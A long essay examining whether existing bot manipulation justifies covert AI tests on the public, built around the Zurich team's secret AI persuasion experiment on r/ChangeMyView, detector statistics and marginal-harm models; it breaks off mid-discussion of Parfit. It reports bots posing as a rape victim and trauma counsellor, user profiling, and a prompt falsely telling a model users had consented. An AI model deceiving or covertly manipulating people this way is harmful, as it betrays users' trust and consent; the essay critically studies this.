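# When Widespread Misuse Justifies Testing AI Systems on the Public

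## The argument and the Reddit experiment that raised it

An in-the-wild test of an AI system is a trial on people or computer systems in their ordinary setting, often without the people's knowledge. Researchers run such tests because people may behave differently when they know they are in a study. These tests are open to objection because the people in them have often not agreed to take part. Some defenders answer that if bots, spammers and propagandists already work on a forum's members every day, one careful study by well-meaning scientists makes little difference to those members. This defence is the existing-misuse argument, and the existing misuse is the manipulation that was already happening before the study.

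The argument came up in 2025 over an experiment by a University of Zurich team. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team used accounts posing as ordinary people to post AI-written comments on a debating forum on Reddit, a website that hosts thousands of user-run discussion boards. The forum's members, its volunteer moderators and Reddit learned of the experiment only after it had ended.

At universities, an ethics committee reviews most research on people before it begins. (In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board, or IRB.) It ordinarily expects informed consent, which means that people are told what the study involves and agree to it. It can also grant a waiver of consent, which lets researchers study people without asking them first, but only under certain conditions. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, described those conditions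 in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). The risk must be low, by which Hurst meant similar to the risks of daily life. US research rules have a similar standard called minimal risk. No other scientific method can be able to answer the question, and the knowledge must be worth the intrusion. Researchers must debrief people afterwards by telling them that they were in a study, explaining why nobody asked them, and letting them withdraw their data. Hurst also wanted researchers to get consent from whoever looks after the community, just as they would ask a school's administration before studying its pupils.

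### What the researchers did

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost 4 million members. Someone posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and every direct reply must challenge at least some part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards its writer a "delta" (∆). The forum is unusually convenient for studying persuasion because posters ask to hear the other side and say publicly when an argument has changed their minds.

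The team described its procedure in an unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* Software first dropped any post that called for knowledge of events after December 2023, which the oldest of the language models would have lacked. It then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them for topic and readability:

- Generic: the models saw only the title and text of the post.
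- Personalised: the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-aligned: a single model, which the team had trained further on old comments that won deltas, wrote in the forum's own style.

For each post, the system generated sixteen candidate replies, and another model judged them in a knockout tournament. The winning reply appeared under one of the team's accounts after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read the comments before they appeared to make sure none was harmful or unethical.

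That human check let through comments from accounts that claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The CMV Mod Team listed these accounts in *META* (2025), the announcement that broke the news. 404 Media found in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that the team's instructions to its profiling model said the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", although they had done neither.

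The bots answered 1,061 posts. More than half of these posts later disappeared from the forum, so the team analysed only the remaining 478.

| Replies written by | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| AI, community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
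| People on the forum | 3% | 2–3% | (not applicable) |

By this measure the AI was three to six times as persuasive as the forum's human members, though the size of the gap should be treated with caution, partly because half the posts were lost. The intervals in the first two rows overlap almost entirely, so the experiment gives no good evidence that profiling people, one of the things the moderators objected to most, made the arguments more persuasive.

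Sources disagree about how many comments the bots posted. The moderators counted about 1,700, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 deltas per 100 comments. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 1,532 comments from 33 accounts in it. The paper found that over two-thirds of them claimed an identity for the writer or played on one of the reader's. The archive's count is the best one to use when describing what the bots wrote, because anyone can check it. The persuasion rates are based on the 478 posts alone.

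The researchers' draft slightly overstates how well their bots escaped notice. It says that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments, and takes this as a hint of how well networks of AI bots could blend in. But within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, which left them working but hid their posts from everyone else. One member, Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, told the podcast Community Signal about taking one account for a foreign government's misinformation campaign and regretting not reporting it.

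### What the ethics board advised, and how it ended

The university's ethics board had reviewed the plan in 2024, as one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. It called the study "exceptionally challenging". A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the board had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed AI content, so the researchers did not follow the last recommendation, but the board's advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team also later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the board, which would mean that the board never assessed the experiment that took place.

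On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators, as their debriefing plan required. They admitted and apologised for breaking the rules, but said that the subject was important enough to justify it. In *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (The Atlantic, 2025), one moderator said that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile reaction. The moderators complained to the university and asked for a public apology and a promise not to publish. The university formally warned the principal investigator but declined to advise against publication, saying that the project had yielded important insights and that "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal".

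The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April. Within a few days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, had called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and banned the accounts, and the researchers had given up publication. They later apologised for the study itself. The university promised a detailed investigation and stricter review, including coordination with online communities before any such experiment. No result of that investigation seems to have appeared in English. The press has not named the researchers, partly because one of them reported receiving dozens of death threats.

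### The defence and the objections

The researchers argued mainly that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who meet a propaganda bot do not know that it is one. Earlier studies of AI persuasion had mostly used paid volunteers who knew they were being watched. Such studies lack ecological validity, which is how closely a study's setting resembles the real setting it draws conclusions about. The researchers added that people on this forum ask for counter-arguments, that a human had read every bot comment, and that the bots' 10 to 15 comments a day were negligible on a forum that averages 7,000. By those figures, the bots posted at most about 0.2% of the forum's comments.

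Most of the scholars who commented were unpersuaded, for different reasons. Carissa Véliz, an Oxford ethicist quoted in The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, objected to manipulating and deceiving people who had not consented, which would be a problem even if nobody had been harmed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, argued that the experiment had caused harm and cited the forum's reaction as evidence. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the forum works only if members trust that they are arguing with people, and that the experiment had given them a reason to doubt it. The moderators agreed, and said they would have refused permission if asked.

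MacGregor and Hurst were milder. MacGregor thought the researchers meant well and blamed a system in which nobody had the power to stop them. When asked what a board should have decided, Hurst did not say it should have rejected the study. Hurst would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing, and conceded that a reviewer might not have foreseen a bot posing as a trauma therapist. I think that concession is the most useful comment anyone made on the affair, because it separates what a board could have known from what came out afterwards.

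Several critics doubted that the deception was necessary. The moderators pointed to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Christian Tarsney of the University of Texas at Austin told The Atlantic that the main finding matched what laboratory experiments had already shown. Later work has strengthened this objection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) covers four experiments in which people debated by text without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. All of them had given informed consent, but they therefore knew they were in a study, which the Zurich team had wanted to avoid. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy moved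 them by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question.

### "Could" and "already do"

Two different claims about other people's misbehaviour run through this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The researchers defended the experiment by saying that bad actors could do the same. In a reply that appears in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they wrote that AI's persuasive powers are open to everyone and that "malicious actors could already exploit" them at scale, for example to manipulate elections. This is a claim about capability, and it would be true even of a forum that had never had a bot. It is a reason to want the research, because a threat that nobody has measured is hard to prepare for, but it doesn't show that the research is harmless. If nobody has yet used AI to manipulate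 a forum's members, researchers who do so to prove it is possible are the first to intrude on them.

The other claim, made mostly by commentators, is that bots already do this to this forum's members. A reader of Retraction Watch, guessing at how the team might have won approval, suggested that the team could have shown the forum to be "already full of automated manipulation just as bad or worse". In that case the study would not have increased harm by much. This is the full existing-misuse argument, and it is relevant to harm because it compares the forum with and without the experiment. Another reader replied that outsiders should not get to decide that a community is "so rotten our rules don't have to be respected".

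The researchers nearly made the second claim. MacGregor recalled that much of their argument about harm was that comments like these "happen all the time online", and their remark about negligible traffic suggests similar reasoning. Patrick O'Keefe, the host of Community Signal, summed up the attitude as "what's a few more?" and rejected it because those who hold it stop treating forum members as people.

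Other writers accept that bots are common and draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Unauthorised AI Bots on Reddit are Eroding Sociality* (2025), many other posters on the forum are probably bots too, which makes any measurement of persuasion there dubious. A bot that posts opinions and awards deltas would corrupt the results directly, whereas one that only comments would blur the comparison with human commenters. This is awkward for the existing-misuse argument, because the more manipulation a setting contains, the less a new bot adds to it, but the less anyone can learn there about how people respond. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research says companies are probably running many more such experiments with even less oversight, and demands disclosure from everyone for that reason.

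### The argument in four premises

All the parts of the argument appeared in the Zurich affair, though nobody stated it in full. Two terms help state it. The marginal harm of a test is the harm with the test minus the harm there would have been without it. A baseline is what we compare a person's situation with to decide whether something harmed them.

1. The setting already contains much manipulation. This is false if manipulation is in fact rare in that particular place, however common it may be on the internet at large.
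2. A test therefore adds little harm. This is false if the test does something to people that the existing manipulation does not, or reaches people whom it misses, or damages something that they share, such as trust.
3. Adding little harm makes the test minimal risk. This is false if minimal risk means little risk by the standard of an ordinary, reasonably safe life, and the setting is already worse than that.
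4. Minimal-risk research of high value may go ahead without consent where asking would spoil it. This is false if deceiving people wrongs them even when it does them no harm, or if the community's own permission is necessary as well.

The conclusion is that the test may go ahead without consent. Each premise leans on the one before, so a defender needs all four.

The claim that bad actors could do the same supports only the fourth premise, by helping to show that the research has value. It cannot replace the first premise, because a team that has shown only that manipulation is possible has no existing misuse to subtract from the harm of its test. The marginal harm is therefore the full harm of the test.

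The argument depends most on its wording in the third premise. "Little harm" in the second premise means little compared with what already happens on the forum, whereas "minimal risk", as Hurst explained it, is measured against daily life. The two standards agree only if the forum is about as safe as life elsewhere, and the argument starts from the assumption that it isn't. Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist alone would probably have taken the Zurich study out of the low-risk category, because people do not share traumatic events in everyday life. That judgement did not depend on how many other bots were on the forum.

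As for the first premise, the Zurich draft does not estimate how many bots were active on r/ChangeMyView before the team added its own. MacGregor said that bots were "invading us daily" and that the moderators were constantly shutting them down, which is evidence that bots do arrive but also that many are removed. One Retraction Watch reader claimed, without a source, that Reddit was "basically 95% bots". The claim was a reply to someone who had no doubt that the members of their small group, devoted to a fifteen-year-old video game, were human.

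## How much manipulation is already there

The existing-misuse argument starts from the claim that the people in a test already meet a lot of manipulation. Plenty of large numbers seem to support that claim, but most of them count something else. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- automated accounts, which software runs;
- AI-written text, whoever posts it and for whatever reason;
- deceptive AI text, which hides its origin or purpose in order to influence readers;
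- deceptive text that changes readers' minds.

One of these figures can be high while the next is low. Many automated accounts disclose that they are automated, and many people use AI to tidy up prose they post under their own names. The argument requires figures for deceptive text and its effects, including deceptive text written without AI, which no AI detector will find.

### Automated accounts

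Security companies' figures for "bot traffic" are the least useful evidence here, because they measure requests to web servers. A search engine's crawler may copy every page of a forum, and a scanner may probe the server for weaknesses thousands of times, but neither communicates with the forum's members. A propaganda account can reach thousands of readers with a few dozen requests. Bots could therefore make up most of a site's traffic even if nobody was manipulating its users.

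Counts of accounts are more relevant, but they vary widely. For Twitter (now X), *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026), a study of sentiment on social media, cites figures from under 5% to 43%. The low figure comes from the platform's own disclosures and covers false or spam accounts among the daily users it could earn money from. The high figure is the share of accounts labelled as bots in a research sample, which may not represent the whole platform. Another common estimate, 9–15%, dates from 2017, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), so it predates ChatGPT.

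*Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) is the best census of Reddit's bots. Reddit users often reply "good bot" or "bad bot" to automated comments, and two websites tally these votes. The researchers took the 3,389 accounts with at least ten votes, retrieved their posting histories and sorted them into 18 types, from gaming bots to moderation tools. The number of active bots has fallen since early 2022. Most of the automated activity in the census comes from AutoModerator, Reddit's own program for helping moderators run their forums, which has posted more than 600 million comments since 2015 and is now roughly ten times as active as all the other accounts combined.

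Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the census reveals little about deceptive bots, which may delete their accounts before they collect ten votes. They think covert bots are a less severe problem on Reddit than elsewhere because moderators and members watch for them, but they cannot test that with their data.

Reddit's disclosures deal with misuse more directly. Its moderation models prevent 23 million views of spam a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21*. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports a figure of two million inauthentic votes a day, along with Reddit's claim that users saw 20% less spam in the first three months of 2026 than in the previous three. Reddit markets its conversations as authentic, so it has a reason to advertise its successes. More importantly, the 23 million figure counts only views that were prevented. It shows that people attempt a great deal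 of manipulation on Reddit, but the argument depends on how much gets through.

### AI-written text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026, about one in four crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, nine out of ten biomedical papers showed signs of AI-assisted writing or editing. Using AI to write or edit a text doesn't make it manipulative, so these figures don't measure how much manipulation there is.

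Reddit seems to have much less. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, collected everything posted in 51 popular forums from 2022 to 2024, including r/ChangeMyView. Detectors do badly on short texts, so the researchers kept only those of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 9.0 million comments and 2.1 million posts. They counted a text as AI-written only if their detector put the probability at 99% or more. These were the highest shares they found:

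| Type of forum | Comments, highest month | Posts, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 6.33% (r/askscience) | 6.00% (r/CryptoCurrency) |
| Social support | 7.69% (r/malefashionadvice) | 4.16% (r/tifu) |
| Discussion | 1.28% (r/politics) | 3.45% (r/changemyview) |
| Identity | 8.46% (r/teenagers) | 7.53% (r/socialism) |
| Chit-chat | 3.13% (r/funny) | 3.30% (r/CasualConversation) |

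Discussion forums had the least AI text in their comments, perhaps because people go there to give their own views. The 3.45% figure for posts on r/ChangeMyView comes from the third quarter of 2024, just before the Zurich experiment began. It is the closest thing to a measurement of how much AI text the forum had before the experiment, though it includes posts by people who asked a chatbot to polish an opinion as well as any posts by bots.

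404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* reports a more recent and higher figure. About one in ten Reddit posts of more than 250 words was AI-written, though comments were far less likely to be. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, analysed about a million posts that users of its browser extension had scrolled past on five platforms over two months. This method has the advantage of counting what people see, but the users were volunteers, and the false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 is the company's own estimate. On LinkedIn, where people post under their real names to impress employers, about 40% of long posts were AI-written, so AI text can evidently be very common even where most accounts belong to real people.

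### The arithmetic of detection

All these estimates rely on detectors, and when AI text is rare even a fairly good detector gives misleading totals. Suppose that AI wrote 2% of a forum's comments, and that a detector catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of human comments. Out of 10,000 comments:

| | Comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 200 | 160 |
| Human-written | 9,800 | 490 |
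| Total | 10,000 | 650 |

The detector flags 6.5% of the comments, more than three times the share AI actually wrote, and people wrote three quarters of the flagged ones. It would still flag 5% of comments on a forum with no AI text.

A researcher who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), or 2%, as it should. But the answer is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the researcher thinks the rate is 4%, the formula gives 3.3%, and if 6%, it gives 0.7%. An error of one percentage point in that rate can make AI text look over one and a half times as common as it is, or only about a third as common.

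*Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) used a detector that wrongly flagged 1.70% of human text from Reddit. It flagged about 1.30% of Reddit posts from January to November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if almost none were AI-written. La Cava and colleagues give the study's overall result as around 2.5% of 982,000 posts up to July 2024. If that is the raw share of flagged posts, humans probably wrote between half and two thirds of them.

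Researchers have two main ways to deal with false alarms. One is to correct for them statistically, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* does. Without the correction, its estimate of AI text on the web before commercial chatbots would have been substantially higher. The other is to set a very strict threshold, as La Cava and colleagues did, and accept that the detector will miss a lot of AI writing. Lowering their threshold from 99% to 95% doubled the estimate, but the extra texts could be AI writing that the stricter setting missed or human writing flagged by mistake. Even the strict setting flagged some repetitive, badly punctuated text posted on r/teenagers before ChatGPT. The researchers attribute it to older text generators, though teenagers might have written it themselves.

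The opposite error, missing AI text, is more serious with newer models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, had four language models write replies to real Reddit posts and tested whether the standard detector that La Cava and colleagues used could tell them from human text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the detector scored 0.79 on comments by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, but only 0.55 to 0.66 on the other three. A second detector did better but still performed poorly on two of them.

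Ibrahim and Zaki therefore did not estimate what share of Reddit is AI-written. They compared how average detector scores had changed in different kinds of forum between 2021–22 and 2024–25, so that any constant bias in the detector would cancel out. AI-written posts had increased by 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums, but comments showed no such difference. Detectors are weakest on comments, which is what the Zurich bots wrote. A low count may mean that a forum's comments contain little AI text or that the detector misses it. Someone who defends a test by pointing to existing misuse therefore cannot assume that AI comments are common but undetected.

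### Output and effect

Even an exact count of deceptive comments would not show how much harm they do, because influence campaigns produce plenty of text that hardly anyone notices. OpenAI looks for such campaigns among ChatGPT users and publishes its findings. Its report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes one Russian and one Iranian operation. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. They also posted AI-written social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

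The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to write campaign material. Antoniuk reports that some of their false claims still spread widely enough to draw official denials. OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5, which no operation it had previously disrupted had reached. A count of AI-written comments would have detected part of the Iranian campaign but missed most of the Russian one.

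An earlier report, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), described a sham expert institute with a website full of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that rated Russia favourably. It appears to have reached relatively small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher household electricity bills. Of these cases, this is the closest to what the Zurich bots did, and it confirms that covert operators use AI to write social media comments.

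These reports are limited evidence of effects. OpenAI sees only the operators who use its models and get caught, and they may be the clumsier ones. It can sometimes trace how far a claim spread, but it has little way of knowing whether anyone believed it. Operators who report to a superior also have a reason to exaggerate their success.

Votes are no better as a measure of persuasion. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores that readers gave to AI and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. They found a consistent difference in 26, and the AI comments scored higher in 25 of those. For posts, when there was a clear difference, the human ones more often scored higher, including in the only quarter when r/ChangeMyView had a clear difference. Readers may vote for a comment because it is polite or well organised without changing their minds.

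### From the whole platform to one forum

A defender of the Zurich experiment would need to know how much manipulation was already on r/ChangeMyView itself, because Reddit's forums differ too much for an average to help. La Cava and colleagues found very little AI text on r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. But *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes marketing firms flooding Reddit, especially r/biohackers, with fake posts in the hope that chatbots will repeat them to people asking about health. A researcher on r/biohackers might have a good case for the first premise, but that case would not apply to a forum where moderators ban undisclosed AI and remove what they find.

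A rough calculation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The Zurich team called its 10 to 15 comments a day negligible next to the forum's 7,000. Suppose that 1.28% of those 7,000 were already AI-written, the highest monthly share that La Cava and colleagues found for comments in any discussion forum. That makes about 90 a day, so the experiment increased the forum's AI comments by between a ninth and a sixth. If the strict threshold missed half of the AI comments, the increase was still between 6% and 8%. The calculation applies a figure for long comments to all comments, and it takes no account of how many were deceptive. Even so, the team's bots may have been a noticeable part of the forum's AI traffic. (How harm grows with the number of bots is a separate question.)

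To establish the first premise for a particular forum, a researcher would have to record comments as they appear. Ibrahim and Zaki excluded deleted and removed items, which suited their question, but doing the same here would leave out any manipulation that members read before a moderator removed it. The researcher would also need to know how long each comment stayed up and roughly how many people saw it. The researcher should measure the detector's false-alarm rate on comments posted to the forum before ChatGPT, and its detection rate on replies that current models write to the forum's posts.

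Someone would then have to check the flagged accounts for invented identities, coordination or hidden sponsors, and check the accounts the detector had passed for the same signs, since people can also deceive without AI. On r/ChangeMyView, researchers could even estimate the effects of deception by comparing how often deceptive and honest replies to the same post won a delta. The moderators' records of removed content would be especially useful for this work. The Zurich team could hardly have asked for those records and explained why it wanted them, because it was keeping its experiment secret from the moderators.

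## How much harm one more bot adds

Suppose a researcher has done that work and found that a forum does receive a great deal of deceptive text. The second premise of the existing-misuse argument, that a test there adds little harm, doesn't follow from the first. Even in a forum full of manipulation, the next bot can do as much harm as the first one did, or more. The amount depends on how harm grows as manipulation accumulates, which varies with the kind of harm.

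### Marginal harm as a formula

Let H(x) be the harm that x deceptive comments do to a forum, with H(0) = 0. If a is the existing misuse and t is what the test adds, the marginal harm of the test is

H(a + t) − H(a)

On a forum with no existing misuse, the same test would do harm H(t). A defender of the test needs the marginal harm to be much smaller than H(t). Existing misuse makes it smaller only if each further comment does less harm than the one before.

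The table below is for a hypothetical forum that already has 1,000 bot comments and a test that adds 400. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| How harm grows | Test on a clean forum | Test on top of 1,000 comments | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion: H(x) = x | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| More and more slowly: H(x) = √x | 20 | 5.8 | 29% |
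| Faster and faster: H(x) = x² | 160,000 | 960,000 | 600% |

If harm grows in proportion to the number of comments, the existing misuse doesn't change how much harm the test adds. If harm accelerates, the existing misuse makes the test six times as harmful as it would be on a clean forum. Only the square-root curve helps the defender, and only to a limited extent. For the test to do a twentieth of the harm it would do on a clean forum, the forum would already need about 40,000 bot comments, a hundred times as many as the test adds. The earlier rough estimate for r/ChangeMyView was about 90 AI-written comments a day, against the Zurich team's 10 to 15. Even if all 90 were deceptive, under a square-root curve the experiment would still do 16% to 20% of the harm it would do on a clean forum.

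The formula does not include the forum's total traffic, because most of it came from people and was not misuse. The Zurich team compared its own comments with that total when it called them negligible.

Harm can also come all at once. Suppose members tolerate bots until they stop believing they are talking to people, then leave, and the forum collapses. If this happens at 1,200 bot comments, a test that adds 400 does nothing to a forum without bots but destroys one that already has 1,000 bot comments. If it happens at 800, the second forum has already collapsed, so the test does no further damage. Researchers would rarely know the threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000 comments, adding 400 to the existing 1,000 has a 10% chance of causing the collapse, while adding 400 to a forum without bots has none.

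### People whom the test deceives or profiles

The harm of deceiving people grows roughly in proportion to the number of people deceived. In the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied, the Zurich bots' 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so almost every comment entered a new discussion and usually addressed a new person. In 657 of the comments, the bot claimed an invented identity or life history. Someone who confides in a fake trauma counsellor is no less deceived because a marketing bot fooled another member the week before. Likewise, when software infers a member's ethnicity and politics from old posts, the harm to that member is no smaller because somebody has already profiled a stranger.

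One more bot could add less harm if the test reached only people whom other bots had already manipulated. A second profile of the same person may reveal little that the first did not. The same is not true of a second lie, which usually concerns something new.

There is some evidence on how repeated manipulation affects one person's opinions. The eight-week experiment with a stealthy chatbot, by Kalla and two co-authors, concerned universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Weekly surveys found no clear build-up of the effect. The experiment can't support a defender who argues that persuasion levels off quickly, because the weekly effects were too small to distinguish from zero. After eight weeks, 40% of the people assigned to the stealthy chatbot had not had a single conversation in which the policy came up.

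The experiment is also a poor guide to how strongly the Zurich bots affected people. A single conversation openly about the policy moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden persuader's main problem was too few chances to persuade, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more. The Zurich bots did not have this problem, because every post on r/ChangeMyView invites others to change the poster's mind.

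### Trust between members

Trust depends on what members believe about bots, which may have little to do with how many bots there are. While nobody noticed the Zurich bots, they probably did little damage to trust in the forum. Trust fell when the moderators announced the experiment, and how far it fell must have depended on what each member had assumed until then. One reader of Retraction Watch, who thought the study had broken a trust that was "deceptive and misplaced to begin with", had little left to lose. Another wrote that people are willing to change their minds online because they feel they are talking to a person, and that if AI became prevalent, "I at least would become unpersuadable".

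The second reader was describing the point at which they personally would give up on the forum. A debating forum needs most of its members not to reach that point, which is why Sara Gilbert thought the loss of trust could threaten the forum.

Nobody seems to have measured trust on r/ChangeMyView before and after the announcement, so the evidence comes from elsewhere. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants dealt with a manipulative AI agent, and some of them saw disclosures of its tactics. Participants' trust in AI in general fell whether or not they saw the disclosures. The researchers took the final measurement after debriefing everyone, so learning about the manipulation may have caused part of the drop. Members of r/ChangeMyView also learned the truth afterwards, but the experiment measured trust in AI, not trust in other people.

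When bots pose as people, suspicion can easily fall on real people, so a few dozen fake accounts could cast doubt on thousands of real ones. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) analysed the Twitter accounts that members of the public had submitted to Botometer, a tool that estimates whether an account is automated. Compared with a sample of 3.2 billion tweets, the submitted accounts were mainly ordinary, established ones that posted about politics in English. After someone checked an account, it was more likely to stop posting than similar accounts were. Some of these may have been real bots that Twitter removed, so this doesn't prove that suspicion drives people away. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites research suggesting that suspicion of automation could weaken trust between people whether or not any AI is involved.

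One more bot probably does little damage to trust while members suspect nothing, much more once they start to wonder, and little again after they have given up. Existing misuse reduces the harm of a test only in the last stage. In the middle stage it increases the harm, because a university's test confirms the suspicions of members who are already uneasy.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, said that the experiment had also undermined public trust in science. Spam and propaganda don't count as existing misuse for this harm, because spammers don't use a university's reputation and so don't reduce people's trust in researchers. Here *a* is the number of earlier covert studies that the public knows about, which is probably close to zero on most forums.

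### Moderators' time and research data

Many of Reddit's volunteer moderators are already overstretched. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a study of the tools they use to review reported content, says that they struggle to keep up and that much rule-breaking material stays online. It also cites earlier research linking the growing workload to poorer well-being. AI text is especially slow to deal with because moderators have to judge it from context and small clues.

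When people are close to the limit of what they can do, a little more work causes a lot more delay. A standard model of queues, in which work arrives at random and some jobs take longer than others, gives the average backlog as

load ÷ (capacity − load)

Suppose a team of moderators can handle 100 reports a day. If the daily load rises from 50 to 60, the average backlog grows from 1 report to 1.5. If it rises from 85 to 95, the backlog grows from about 6 to 19. The same ten extra reports add about 27 times as much backlog in the second case. Existing misuse is one reason moderators get that close to capacity.

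When moderating takes more time than volunteers have, some of them quit. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) cites a study in which lack of time was one of the two main reasons volunteer moderators quit, along with conflict with fellow moderators. If nobody replaces them, the quality of the community may decline, and some moderators close the community instead of handing it over. Each additional bot eventually adds less work for moderators, because they spend no time on comments they never get to, but readers then have to put up with those comments.

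A covert study also creates work for moderators that ordinary spam does not. After the Zurich team's bots stopped running, the moderators had to complain to the university and explain to the community what had happened, which may have taken more of their time than the bots had. Their announcement drew about 1,500 comments, roughly as many as the bots had posted.

The forum is also a source of research data, and here a threshold is easy to find. Ibrahim and Zaki concluded that requests for information on Reddit had not declined after ChatGPT's release. AI-written posts could have hidden a fall in human ones, so they worked out how many it would take. They could rule out an 8.3% decline only if machine-written posts had risen by less than 5.1%. Bots could therefore accumulate for some time before one more batch undermined this conclusion.

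The number of fake posts needed to make a study unreliable varies, and it is much lower for small studies. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) used 153 Reddit posts and the reactions to them to examine how users judge legal advice from AI. The paper acknowledges that hidden advertising might have inflated the number of favourable accounts. Eight fake posts would make up about 5% of a sample that size.

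An honest test does less damage to later research data than the same amount of spam. The Zurich accounts are on a public list, so researchers can remove the bots' comments, whereas spammers publish no such list. People's replies to the bots are harder to clean up, because they are human text prompted by the experiment.

### Ten teams instead of one

If this reasoning justifies one laboratory's experiment, it justifies the same experiment by any other laboratory in the same position. Suppose that ten laboratories each add 400 comments to the forum that began with 1,000, and that harm follows the square-root curve, the one most favourable to them. Together they raise the number of comments to 5,000 and the harm by √5,000 − √1,000, or 39.1. The last laboratory adds only √5,000 − √4,600, or 2.9, to the harm. If each laboratory reported only the harm it added on top of the other nine, every report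 would be correct, but an ethics board that added them up would get 28.9, which is 26% less than the harm they do together.

If harm accelerates, teams that ignore each other underestimate the harm they do together. Under the square curve, a team that knows only about the original 1,000 comments estimates its marginal harm at 960,000. Ten such estimates add up to 9.6 million, but the joint harm is 24 million. If the forum has a breaking point somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 comments, the ten teams make its collapse certain, even though any team that expected to be the only one could have predicted that it would probably do no harm.

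### Parfit, Kagan and Nefsky on small contributions

Philosophers have argued about this pattern at length since Parfit (1984) described the Harmless Torturers in *Reasons and Persons*. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can feel, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit thought that each torturer still acts just as wrongly, and offered two explanations.

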